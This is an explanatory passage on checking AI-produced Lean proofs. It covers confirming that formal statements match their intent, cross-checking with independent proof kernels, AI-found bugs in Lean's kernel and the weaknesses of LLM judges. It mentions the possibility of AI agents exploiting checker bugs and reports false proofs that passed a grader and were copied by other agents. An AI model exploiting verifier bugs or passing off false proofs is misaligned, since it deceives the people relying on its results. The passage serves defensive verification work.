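*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) explains that a proof Lean accepts is correct relative to the formal statement and everything the proof depends on. An operator therefore also has to confirm that the statement is the intended one and that the proof adds no assumptions of its own. *Eureka* (2026) describes a proof-writing service that uses a separate verifier for this. The verifier compares the submitted theorem with the original, rejects proofs that contain gaps or any assumptions beyond three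 standard ones, and then runs the proof through Lean again.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 went through many such checks. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the proof's 17 million lines, two independent tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separately written checkers accepted it. One of these checkers took less than 28 minutes to check the whole proof (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*), so a platform could probably check ordinary proofs twice before adding them to a library.

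Using several proof checkers is safer than using one because a bug that lets a false proof through one is unlikely to be in the others too, especially if different people wrote them in different programming languages. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that this became more important in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding bugs and people found several within a short time in Lean's kernel, the small program that has to approve every proof, and in other checkers. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. Panels of LLM judges offer less protection because the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

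These programs can't determine whether a formal statement expresses what a mathematician meant. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes two ways to address this. Palomar, a registry of Lean proofs that opened in August 2026, adds an AI review of whether the formal statement matches the informal one, but Palomar warns in its policy that this is not expert review. The reviewer is again an LLM judge, which may pass a statement that only looks right.

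In Tau Ceti, a Lean library written by AI agents, new definitions start out untrusted. A definition gains trust by surviving reviews that try to find fault with it, and through the results that agents later build on it. DeepMind's library had no such waiting period, and other agents could copy a false proof as soon as the grader accepted it. Counting later use would not have helped, because the false proofs were the ones agents were copying.
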